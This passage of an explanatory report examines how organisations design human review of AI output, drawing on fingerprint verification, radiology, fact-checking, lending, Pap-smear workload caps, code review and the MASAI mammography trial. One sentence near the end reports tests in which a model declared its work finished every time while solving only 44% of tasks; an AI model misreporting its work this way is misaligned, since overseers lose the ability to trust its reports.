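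### Blind verification of fingerprints

Forensic laboratories faced a similar problem with human advice. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared it with the FBI. A computer search returned a list of similar prints, and an FBI examiner decided that the fingerprint matched one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man, and Mayfield was released.

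Four examiners had agreed, but the last three knew that someone before them had declared a match, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions. The FBI Laboratory later adopted blind verification for some cases. A second examiner studies the prints without seeing the first examiner's conclusion, notes or markings, and the laboratory then compares their conclusions. A laboratory using this method has to send some exclusions for verification as well as matches, because otherwise the second examiner could infer what the first one decided.

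In a tiny study in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed how far another person's conclusion can sway an expert. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Three contradicted their earlier judgment and called the pair a non-match, one could not decide, and one still called it a match.

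A 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues also found evidence that separate examinations catch errors. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of those where the prints came from the same person. Other examiners checking the same pairs independently would have caught all of the false matches and most of the false exclusions.

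One clear advantage of blind verification over the judge-first procedure in the heart-sound experiment is that nobody asks the second examiner to reconsider after learning what the first one thought. But the two examiners can still make the same mistake. A search through millions of prints picks out the ones that look most alike, and a second examiner working blind might have found Mayfield's print as convincing as the first did. Blind verification also doesn't hide the computer's conclusion. In a later experiment, Dror and colleagues found that examiners made more false matches with prints near the top of the computer's list, even when the true match was further down.

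## Choosing what to hide and in which cases

Laboratories that use blind verification for only some fingerprints have decided that hiding a conclusion isn't always worth the effort. Similarly, an organisation that hides all of an AI system's recommendations from reviewers loses the good ones along with the bad, so it makes sense to hide only those that do more harm than good. The organisation can identify these by hiding the AI's answer in a random share of cases and comparing the results with those from the remaining cases.

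### Measuring reliance by hiding at random

In a hypothetical trial, an AI system recommends yes or no in 4,000 cases. Software hides the recommendation in a random half of them, a reviewer decides every case, and auditors later establish the right answers. They find that the AI was wrong in 5% of each half.

| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Reviewer agreed with it | 1,520 (80%) | 1,824 (96%) |
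| AI wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer agreed with it | 30 (30%) | 75 (75%) |
| Reviewer's correct decisions, of 2,000 | 1,590 (79.5%) | 1,849 (92.5%) |

When the AI's answer was hidden, the reviewer made the same decision as the AI in 77.5% of cases, because both are often right. Agreement rose to 95% when the answer was visible. The difference of about 17 points measures how much the reviewer relied on the AI. The cases with visible answers are not enough to measure this on their own, because a reviewer with good judgment and one who copies the AI might both agree with it 95% of the time.

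When reviewers saw the AI's answer, they made 304 more correct decisions where the AI was right and 45 fewer where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose, but the detection rate fell from 70% to 25%. Showing the answer is still the better policy here, unless accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

Measuring the change in agreement requires no audit and fairly few cases. With 200 cases in each half, the estimated 17-point change would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Detection is much harder to measure when errors are rare. Those 400 cases would contain only 20 AI errors, so the estimated 45-point fall in detection would have a margin of error of about 39 points. With the 200 errors in the full trial, the margin is about 12 points.

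Comparing cases where the AI's recommendation is shown with cases where it is hidden measures the full effect of showing it, including any change in how hard the reviewer works. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of any habits the reviewer has already picked up from the AI, because those also affect the cases where the recommendation is hidden.

### When AI estimates misled radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this kind with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They worked with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history, both chosen at random. The AI never used the clinical history. Some radiologists read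 the same patient's X-rays under each condition, at least two weeks apart. The average opinion of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose when the AI put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and fell when it put the probability in the middle of the range. The estimates also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

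Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes, one of which was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted the data, the AI's evidence counted for 0.26 of its full weight and the radiologists' own for 0.87. Underweighting alone wastes good advice but does not make decisions worse, because a reviewer who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves somewhat.

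The harm came from double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. A faint shadow that had already raised a radiologist's suspicion could raise it again when the AI reported a 40% probability. The model implies that the AI's estimate pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in about a fifth of readings.

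The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, assuming a human reading costs $10. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide nearly everything if a missed case costs less than about $100. If a missed case costs far more, people should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. The AI was an academic system published in 2019, so a hospital would need to measure its own boundaries rather than copy these.

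### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division of labour on fact-checking. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, gave each statement a calibrated score, meaning that 70% of statements scored 0.7 were true.

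Let V(x) be the share of correct decisions that people make when they see a score of x. An AI system that decides alone calls the statement true if x is above 0.5 and false otherwise, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The AI should decide alone wherever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

In a first experiment with 1,501 people, the AI did better than people when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better between those scores. At a score of 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. A second experiment, with 2,000 other people, compared several designs.

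| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI score | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three scores | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI score | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact score | 74.9% |

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its score on the others made almost no difference. Dividing the work this way also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20 with the score shown, or 16 with it hidden. It should also help with the prevalence effect, because the AI would be wrong about at least 31% of the statements left for people, so errors would not be rare.

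The fact-checkers misused the AI's scores for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave the scores roughly the right weight but were far too confident in their own findings, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points. Correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1, so telling such reviewers to trust the AI more would not fix their main problem.

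The AI can be wrong even when it is confident. At a score of 0.70, the rule has the AI call a statement true because people who see that score do no better, but three in ten such statements are false. Without human review, nobody catches these mistakes. Someone still has to check a random sample of these cases, or the organisation will not notice if the scores stop being calibrated. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an organisation that is more concerned about one kind would need different cutoff scores.

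Better AI leaves fewer decisions for people to make. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the accuracy of different ways to divide the work between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, with web access. Alone, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every decision after seeing its score, accuracy would fall to about 83.0%. Accuracy would be highest, at 86.7%, if people decided 13.9% of the statements and the model decided the rest. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's scores as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

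### What reviewers make of a missing answer

Hiding uncertain scores did little harm to the fact-checkers, who had one question to answer and knew what share of the remaining statements were true. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 259 clinicians, found that hiding part of an AI system's output can have side effects.

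The clinicians read the records of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, showing instead a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions chosen for hiding.

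| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Every clinician in that group had confirmed that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more thought to the conditions with visible predictions. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the first column. Missed treatments rose mainly among clinicians who had not used such tools before.

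The experiment's design also favored hiding, because a working hospital system has no way to identify which of its predictions are wrong. It has to choose what to hide based on its own uncertainty, which will miss some confident mistakes. A hospital could try hiding all of the AI's predictions for a patient instead of only some. It could also tell clinicians how often the condition is present when the AI defers, much as the fact-checkers knew the share of true statements.

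### Showing less than the exact score

Even when a person must make every decision, an organisation can change how much detail that person sees. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing the AI's exact score with a message that the score is above or below a threshold. The threshold is the point at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change the decision. Reviewers know the threshold, so the message leaves out detail without deceiving them.

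Less information can lead to better decisions when people combine information badly. For example, a loan officer should approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying on time, and averages the AI's score with a personal estimate. The AI estimates a 58% chance for one applicant and the officer estimates 40%, so the officer averages these to 49% and refuses the loan. If the officer learns only that the score is above 50%, and such scores average 75%, the combined estimate is 57.5% and the officer approves the loan. Approval is the right decision if the AI has already used everything the officer knows.

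The same message can also do harm. Another applicant has a score of 90% and a personal estimate of 20%. The exact score would give a combined estimate of 55% and lead to approval, but the coarse message gives 47.5% and leads to refusal. Coarsening helps overall only if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years in the field and each judged 60 real applications with known outcomes. With a yes-or-no message at the 50% threshold, they were 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. Given a choice, more than half preferred a yes-or-no message or no AI at all to the exact score.

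The gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions and the best possible ones. Coarsening was the better way to keep a person in the decision, but the lender could have gained the remaining 6 points or so by following the AI every time, because the specialists' own opinions added nothing to its predictions.

The fact-checkers gained almost nothing from coarser scores, with 72.5% accuracy against 72.3%. They could look up evidence that GPT-4o did not have, so their disagreements with it were more often useful. The loan specialists were overriding a system that already used the information available to them. Other differences between the experiments may matter too, including the reviewers' professions and the use of three levels instead of two. But an organisation should first find out whether its reviewers have information that the AI lacks. If they do, a coarse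 signal may hide detail they need to weigh against their own evidence.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

An organisation can also hide the AI's written explanations. Regulators and buyers often ask for explanations because they assume that a reviewer who knows the AI's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations did not appear to reduce over-reliance and in some cases may have increased it.

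*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 people, who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 entries to a competition for health innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of them were experts and the rest were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

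Both groups with AI did better than the people working alone. Those who saw the rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. If most of the recommendations were right, following more of them at random should have improved the results. The lack of improvement suggests that the rationales also led people to accept wrong recommendations they would otherwise have corrected. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary of the experiment, likewise says the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person corrects an AI error.

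Lane and colleagues found that persuasive rationales and consistency across the judging criteria drove the extra agreement. They also saw signs that the rationales made evaluators more likely to reject promising but unconventional entries. When a rationale argued that an untried invention would fail, evaluators had no quick way to test the argument and could judge it only by how convincing it sounded.

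Explanations are more useful when they make checking an answer easier than redoing the task. Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can check it in seconds. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a financial brief can check each figure quickly if it links to its source. A fluent paragraph on why income had grown would make a wrong figure more believable without reducing how much the analyst has to look up.

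An organisation can therefore ask whether a reviewer could use each explanation to prove the AI wrong, and how long that would take. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task unaided, the reviewer will probably skip the check or rely on how well the explanation reads. In that case, it may be better to show reviewers the evidence but hide the AI's argument.

### Telling reviewers that the work came from an AI

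The label "AI" can change how people review. *Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The study randomly varied whether the label attributed the score to a person or an AI, and whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version that Silicon Canals describes, four of the five parts had ticks and the work was worth eight points, but the score was five. The screen showed everything the teachers needed to notice the error.

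The teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand if they thought an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The work was the same, so the label cannot have made the error harder to see. Some teachers may have assumed that a machine would get the arithmetic right.

Labels are often meant to put people on their guard, but they may not do so. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which telling people a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive.

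Hiding the label could remove the extra deference, but it would also deprive reviewers of useful knowledge. An AI system makes different mistakes from a colleague, and someone who knows that it confuses quarterly and year-to-date figures knows where to look. The label would also be hard to hide for long from people who review the same system every day. Hiding the score seems more practical. In judge-first review, a teacher has to add up the ticks before seeing any total, so there is no wrong total to accept, whether it came from an AI system or a colleague.

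### The case against withholding information

Suppose an AI system puts the chance of a tumour at 30%. The hospital's software hides this estimate because estimates in that range mislead radiologists, and the radiologist misses the tumour. The hospital's records will show that it kept a warning from the doctor. The patient's lawyer will ask why, and the patient will not be satisfied to hear that radiologists do better on average without such estimates. Doctors can also object to being held legally responsible for decisions they made without information their employer had.

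*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives this objection some theoretical support. In its model, redesigning information does least to offset people's biases in the decisions where information is most valuable. Hiding detail may therefore be least effective in the highest-stakes decisions.

The design may also serve the provider's interests. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares the cost of mistakes with the person it advises. The provider chooses its messages to influence when that person pays for a closer review, and may give the same message in cases that call for opposite decisions. A hospital that buys such a system should know who set the thresholds and why.

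The reply is that showing the information can harm patients too, though these patients are harder to identify afterwards. Mid-range estimates made the radiologists less accurate, and wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment. A hospital that displays everything accepts those harms. This is a good defence of hiding information only if the hospital has measured the effect on its own staff and cases, rather than relying on somebody else's experiment.

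The hospital can also avoid most of the conflict by hiding the estimate only until the radiologist has signed a reading, as in judge-first review. If the AI flags a possible problem that the reading ruled out, the warning goes to a second radiologist who can act on it. This takes extra staff time, but it is much easier to defend than discarding the warning.

Hiding the AI's answer at random is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether showing it helps. In the hypothetical trial above, hiding the answer led to 259 fewer correct decisions in 2,000 cases. An organisation that had learned this could not reasonably go on hiding half of the answers. It could hide just enough to detect a change in how much reviewers rely on the AI, tell them about the rule, and show them the AI's answer as soon as they had recorded their own.

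## Limits on how much and how fast one person reviews

A reviewer with 400 cases to clear by evening cannot examine each one properly, whatever the software shows or hides. An organisation can limit this load with review caps, each of which addresses a different cause of missed errors. It can cap how many items a person reviews in a day, how quickly they review them, how long they work without a break, or how large a single item may be.

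| Limit | Example | What it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 100 slides | Rushing to meet a target; approval fatigue |
| Minimum minutes per item | No approval in the first four minutes | Complacency |
| Length of session | 20 minutes at an X-ray screen | Vigilance decrement |
| Size of item | 400 lines of program code | Fading attention toward the end of a long item |

In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking helps less than the one before, so slowing down helps most when reviewers are badly rushed. These limits do little to reduce anchoring, automation bias or the prevalence effect.

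### The 100-slide rule

Cervical cancer screening in the United States is the fullest precedent. A screener, usually a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist, searches each slide under a microscope for a few abnormal cells. Most slides are normal, and a missed abnormality may go unnoticed until the woman develops cancer.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave screeners a reason to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988. Inspectors then rechecked 1,200 randomly chosen specimens from Southern California's largest Pap smear laboratory and judged 45 of the results wrong (Los Angeles Times, *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*). The company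 replied that an independent laboratory had read those 45 cases differently. It also said its technologists averaged 81 slides a day, which is below the current federal limit.

The rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory, and those 100 must take at least eight hours. That works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. For shorter days the limit shrinks in proportion, to

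100 × hours spent examining slides / 8,

so a person who screens for four hours may examine 50.

The limit of 100 slides is only a maximum, and the rule forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Accuracy is measured by taking a second look at 10% of the cases the screener called negative and by comparing the screener's abnormal findings with the supervisor's own reading.

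A second person must rescreen at least 10% of all negative cases before the results go out. These include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory re-examines any of that patient's normal slides it still has from the previous five years. It must also compare each screener's results with those of the whole laboratory and investigate discrepancies. These checks give the laboratory several chances to identify a screener who stays within the speed limit but misses many abnormalities.

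The number has a weak basis. In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that the original numbers had no scientific backing. PathologyOutlines, a reference site, gives daily limits of 32 slides in Britain, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. New York State has its own limit of 80 cervical slides, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and removing that exception.

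Many laboratories worked well below these limits. In a comment to federal advisers, the ASCP (2012), a pathologists' society, cited a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported screening fewer than 70 slides a day and only three reported more than 90.

The personal limits seem to have worked less well than intended. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that by his estimate laboratories gave 95% to 99% of their screeners the maximum limit. He had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going too fast. Laboratories would check that nobody had passed 100 slides but forget to divide by the hours worked. When inspectors found a violation, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide the person had examined that day.

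Moriarty credits the workload limits with much of the improvement in screening since 1988. That is plausible, but laboratories introduced rechecks and reviews of old slides in the same period, and nobody ran a trial that would separate the effects of the three changes.

### Counting slides that a computer has already searched

In 2003 the FDA approved a system that photographs each slide and picks out 22 small areas for the screener to look at. The screener can call the slide negative if all 22 look normal, but must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. A similar system followed in 2008, with ten areas per slide. The FDA let people screen up to 200 slides a day with the first system and 170 with the second.

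Nobody in the trials had kept up such a pace for a full day. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, an FDA presentation, explains how the manufacturers reached those numbers. They discarded days on which a screener worked less than four hours, along with data from screeners whose accuracy fell. Then they took a speed near the top of the remaining range and multiplied it by eight hours, with no allowance for breaks. According to Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, the fastest screener in the first system's trial was credited with an average of 230 slides a day but worked only 4.2 hours a day. In the other trial, no screener averaged more than five hours a day.

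The limit was also fixed at 200 regardless of how many slides needed a full examination. Faison estimated from the trial data that looking at the selected areas took 1.35 minutes per slide, and that looking at them and then at the whole slide took 6.15 minutes. A screener who examined half of 200 slides in full, and only the selected areas of the other half, would therefore need twelve and a half hours.

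In 2010 the FDA returned to a limit of 100 but changed the way of counting. A slide on which the screener views only the selected areas counts as half a slide, and one that also needs a full examination counts as one and a half. If a share m of the slides needs the full examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + m, and the daily limit is

100 / (0.5 + m).

| Slides examined in full | Eight-hour limit from the trial timings | Limit since 2010 |
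|---|---|---|
| 22% | 200 | 139 |
| 30% | 172 | 125 |
| 50% | 128 | 100 |

The new method is more cautious, but it lets screeners who overlook suspicious cells legally screen more slides, because they examine fewer in full. A screener who examines 25% of slides in full may screen 133 a day, while one who examines only 15% may screen 154. To counter this, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that screeners fully examine at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that prove abnormal, whichever is greater. It also wanted laboratories to average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, which is 100 actual slides if 20% are examined in full.

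Gutierrez later proposed giving every screener a personal set of weights. The imaging system would start with typical times from a government study of 102 screeners and update them using that person's work over the previous two to four weeks. Weights based only on speed would create a worse version of the same problem, because a screener who rushed for a month would get a higher limit. The proposal's upper and lower bounds on the weights would restrict how much rushing could raise the limit.

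### What happened when screeners sped up

In two small studies, researchers asked screeners to work faster and counted what the screeners found. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System*, followed three screeners with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience in an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% above that pace, but stressed that this was not a quota. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

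| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, was not quite statistically significant. The fall in abnormal findings was significant as published, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. One total implies a final rate of 9.7% instead of 8.3%, and a fall to 9.7% could be due to chance. The screeners' individual results, combined, give 8.6%, which still indicates a real decline.

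Another sign that screeners may have begun to pass over less obvious cases is that, among the slides they called borderline, the share that tested positive for the virus behind most cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%. This share would not be expected to rise if the later patients had simply been healthier.

Their own accounts support that interpretation. The three told the researchers that they had set themselves quotas anyway, and two had used a timer to keep pace. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long, and they treated subtle changes as normal. At times they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they could not work like this routinely.

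By the counting method the FDA adopted later that year, the screeners reviewed about 83 slides a day in the fastest phase. They spent 6.7 hours a day at the microscope, and the limit for that much time would be 84 slides. Their accuracy therefore seems to have slipped at a pace the current rule allows.

The second study used the other imaging system and three different screeners. Elsheikh reports that when they went from 77 slides a day to 114, the share they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two studies included only six screeners in all, too few to establish a safe number of slides per day. The fast phase also always came last, which may have affected the results. The screeners in the first study knew that all their work would be rechecked, which may have made them less careful.

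Elsheikh (2015) summarises a review of earlier research in which workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103 slides, the imaging system helped screeners find more serious abnormalities, but above 103 this benefit disappeared. An organisation that buys an AI system to help its reviewers can lose the gain in accuracy if it uses the system only to make them work faster.

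### Breaks and rotation

A reviewer under a daily cap can still work for four hours without a pause. The half-hour figure that Bainbridge cited is based on Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline in detection that occurred with continuous watching.

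European rules also normally limit airport security screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, after which they can move to another job such as searching bags. Evidence for that exact figure is limited. Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners check simulated baggage for an hour and found that scheduled breaks did not improve detection. However, prohibited items appear far more often in such tests than at real checkpoints, and that alone may help screeners stay alert.

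Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) also did not find the expected decline in a trial of mammogram reading that covered nearly 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each woman's mammograms in batches, and in half of the batches the second person worked through the cases in the opposite order from the first. If attention fades during a batch, reversing the order should help, because the two readers would then be least attentive on different women's mammograms. The readers found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the reversed order and 8.7 with the same order, and detection did not fall as a batch went on.

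Judging a mammogram takes more active thought than watching a dial, and the readers could set their own pace. Most review of AI output is like reading mammograms in both respects. A strict 20-minute limit is therefore hard to justify for someone who reads loan files or contracts, but easier to justify for someone who watches a live feed that rarely changes.

The cytopathology task force concluded that most screeners become less accurate after about four hours. According to Elsheikh, it recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Entering data does not count as a break, because breaks are for mental and muscular rest.

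Rotation gives the reviewer a different task instead of a break. It relieves monotony but not general tiredness, and the reviewer needs time to readjust after each change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who supervise AI agents, along with training in how to recognise fatigue. Rotation could also help reviewers keep the skill that reviewing requires, if they spend part of the week doing the underlying work themselves.

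### The size and pace of code review

Programmers routinely read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, and many teams limit how much code one review may contain. The best-known limits come from SmartBear, which sells software for code review. In 2006, after analysing about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, it advised reviewers to read no more than 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

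SmartBear's main evidence was that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was large or when they read quickly. But SmartBear did not know how many defects each change contained. Large changes often include routine edits, such as renaming a variable in 50 places, that contain few defects. Reviewers may therefore have reported fewer defects per line partly because there were fewer to find, rather than because they were less attentive.

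Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) had better data, from training courses in which programmers reviewed their own exercises and then recorded the defects that surfaced later. Those who read 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in their code. Slower review was still more effective after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for differences in ability. But the programmers chose their own speed, and reviewing your own exercise differs from reviewing a stranger's work.

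In a controlled experiment with 106 participants, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in different files of one code change and varied which file came first. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to the end of a long change. Limiting the size of changes could help, but so could putting dangerous files first.

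AI makes these limits harder to keep. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, published data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes than other teams, their average change was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. These are correlations from a vendor, and they don't measure how many errors reviewers missed. A 1,000-line change from an AI agent takes five hours to read at 200 lines an hour, which means at least four sessions of no more than 90 minutes each.

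Reviewers take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Splitting a large change into small ones helps only if each part makes sense alone. Otherwise a reviewer can approve five harmless-looking pieces without noticing what they do together.

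### Giving reviewers less to review

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that large software organisations were short of reviewers even before AI agents began producing changes. A cap on how much each person reviews makes that shortage visible but does not relieve it, and the alternative is to send fewer items to human reviewers.

Risk tiers do this by matching the time spent to the likelihood of an error. In an invented example, reviewers have 4,000 minutes for 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. A scoring program places 200 outputs in a high-risk group that holds 35 of the errors. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, Lijo's detection curve gives these results:

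| Use of the 4,000 minutes | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes on every output | 22.5 |
| 10 minutes on high-risk outputs, 2.5 on the rest | 13.8 |
| 20 minutes on high-risk outputs, none on the rest | 15.6 |

Spending some time on the low-risk group gives the best result of the three arrangements. It also lets the organisation check whether the scoring still works. If the scores were useless and the high-risk group held only its proportional share of ten errors, the second arrangement would let through 25.6 errors, slightly more than treating everything alike. The consequences of an error should count as well as its likelihood. A million-dollar payment belongs in the top tier even if the AI system almost never gets one wrong.

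Batching combines several requests into one decision. An AI agent that needs to open 30 files can ask once for access to the folder instead of asking 30 times, which reduces approval fatigue. But the reviewer may miss one harmful request among 29 harmless ones, so a batch should contain only actions of the same kind and risk. For example, a request to delete a file should not be in a batch of requests to read files.

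Automatic pre-checks can reject outputs that a person need not see. In the earlier financial brief example, a program could compare each figure with the filing and return any mismatch to the AI system. The check has to be independent of the system that did the work. In one set of tests that Jarmak reports, a model submitted its work as finished in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them.

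The errors that remain after pre-checks are rarer and harder to spot, and their rarity strengthens the prevalence effect. Reviewers need to know exactly what the software checked, or they may assume that anything that passed is entirely correct.

### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of risk tiers was in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women aged 40 to 74 either to that procedure or to one in which a commercial AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

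*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. At that rate, 100 scans would need about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main question was whether fewer readings led to more interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Some of these were visible on the scan, so they are the best available measure of what the radiologists missed.

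| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers, about 11 fewer women, was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. By a standard calculation, the published rates are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did. The increase in cancers found at screening is much firmer evidence of a benefit.

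The trial shows that a well-tested AI system can remove nearly half of the readings without a detectable rise in missed cancers, but risk tiers may not account for the whole result. The AI system also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out, so the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of that support. The trial also does not show whether the radiologists used the time they saved to look more carefully.

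In MASAI, a person still read every woman's scan, so the trial is a poor argument for leaving low-risk items unread. But a radiologist who sees mostly low-scoring scans will find very few cancers and may come to assume that a low score means no cancer. That radiologist would also be the only person in a position to notice if the system got worse.

### How limits fail

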